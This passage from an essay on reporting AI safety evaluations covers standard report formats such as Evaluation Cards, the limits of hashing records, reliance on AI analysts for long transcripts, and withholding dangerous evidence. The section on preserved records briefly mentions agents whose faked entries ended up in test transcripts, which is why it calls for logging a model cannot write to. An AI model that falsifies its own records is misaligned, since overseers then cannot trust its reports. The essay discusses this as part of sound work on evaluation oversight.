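Several groups have tried to standardise what a report must contain, so that readers notice when something is missing. STREAM (2025) covers developers' reports of chemical and biological tests, which should explain what a test measures, how hard the developers tried to draw out the model's ability, how people did on the same questions, and how the results led to the conclusion. Audit Cards, from the same year, focus on the circumstances of an evaluation, including who the evaluators were, what access they had, and whether anybody reviewed the work.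 The Audit Cards paper found that most existing reports omitted crucial details such as conflicts of interest and the level of access.

Both formats mainly specify what to write. Reuel and colleagues observe that most such formats have remained proposals, partly because someone has to fill in the forms. Their Evaluation Cards, launched in 2026, use software to collect the details from existing sources.

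Evaluation Cards address two of the losses in the running example. Each score stays attached to the test that produced it, so a reader can trace a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the set of problems, the subset and the scoring rule. That makes it harder to present a result on one ability as a result on danger in general. The version for officials and other non-specialists also has a fixed place for each test's main caveat, so readers can see when one is missing. If nobody recorded how testers prompted a model, this is stated plainly on the card.

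The cards have so far provided better evidence of the problem than of the cure:

| What Reuel and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of recommended details available for a typical benchmark | 10.7% |
| Benchmarks with a link to a plan registered in advance | None of 635 |
| Basic details needed to repeat a test, when developers reported it | 0% |
| The same details, when outsiders reported the same model and benchmark | 16.6% |
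| Combinations of model and benchmark that only one party had reported | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differed by more than 5% | 94 of 181 |

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look, because a detail in a system card counts as missing if the software's sources didn't include it. The 5% limit also doesn't account for chance. But if about half of the comparable results disagree and nearly all results have no second report to compare with, readers can't tell how many of the single reports a repeat test would confirm.

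In interviews, officials and engineers said they liked the cards, and one called the time savings "huge". The researchers haven't yet tested systematically whether people use the cards well. It is more important to find out whether readers who see the caveat in its fixed place draw more cautious conclusions, and a trial like the one with press releases could settle that.

### What a preserved record cannot fix

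A hash can confirm that a record is authentic even if the test was bad, for example because the prompts were too weak to draw out a dangerous ability. A hash also can't detect a falsehood that was in the file from the start. If somebody had hashed the Hugging Face transcripts afterwards, the hash would have preserved the agents' fakes too. To prevent this, a developer needs a logging system that the model can't write to.

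Length is another obstacle. A person would take about 50 hours to read a million-token transcript, so investigators may have to rely on AI analysts, which also make mistakes. Investigators can require an AI analyst to link every statement to the passage that supports it, then have people check a random sample of statements against the linked passages. People should also read some transcripts in which the analyst found nothing, because checking links won't show what it overlooked.

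Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. If a model gave useful instructions for making a biological weapon, the transcript would give them to everyone who read it. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability being tested. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They suggest showing such material to a few members of an audit team on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary keeps the material confidential but adds a kind of intermediary that tends to drop hedges.

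The better a model does on a test of a dangerous ability, the more reason its developer has to withhold the transcripts. The public will therefore have the least original evidence about the abilities that worry people most.

### The four texts again

The table applies these practices to the invented chain from the system card to the headline.

| What readers lost | What would have kept or exposed it | What could still go wrong |
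|---|---|---|
| "In this test" and "may understate", which the reviewer dropped | A fixed place for the main caveat, and a link to the passage | The next relay drops both |
| The limit to biological weapons, which the regulator dropped | A score tied to a named test and threshold | Readers don't know what the test covers |
| The difference between "below the threshold" and "safe" | A link exposes the change but doesn't prevent it | Most people read only the headline |
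| The fact that the result came from the developer | A named chain and signed documents | Readers take a relay for a check |
| The number of attempts the test allowed | Transcripts, or a random sample of them | They are too long or too dangerous to release |
| How often the test misses dangerous models | Counts from models known to have the ability | Those models don't resemble the new one |

A reader might start at even odds and guess that the test misses one dangerous model in five and that each of the three relays errs one time in twenty. A "below" at the end of the chain would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, which would raise her confidence to 74%. If she can follow a link to the system card, she can check the result there without relying on the relays, which raises the ratio to 4.5 and her confidence to 82%.

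The link can't resolve her remaining doubt, which is about the test itself. She needs the transcripts for that. If they show testers trying as hard as a determined user would, she can return to the original ratio of 18 and be 95% sure. If they show three half-hearted attempts, they are still useful, because she should then end up less confident, below 82%.

The newspaper could have helped her without cryptography by using the headline "AI model passed maker's bioweapon-risk test". That is one word shorter than the headline it printed, and it identifies the test, its subject and its source. The warning about persistent users would have to go in the first paragraph.
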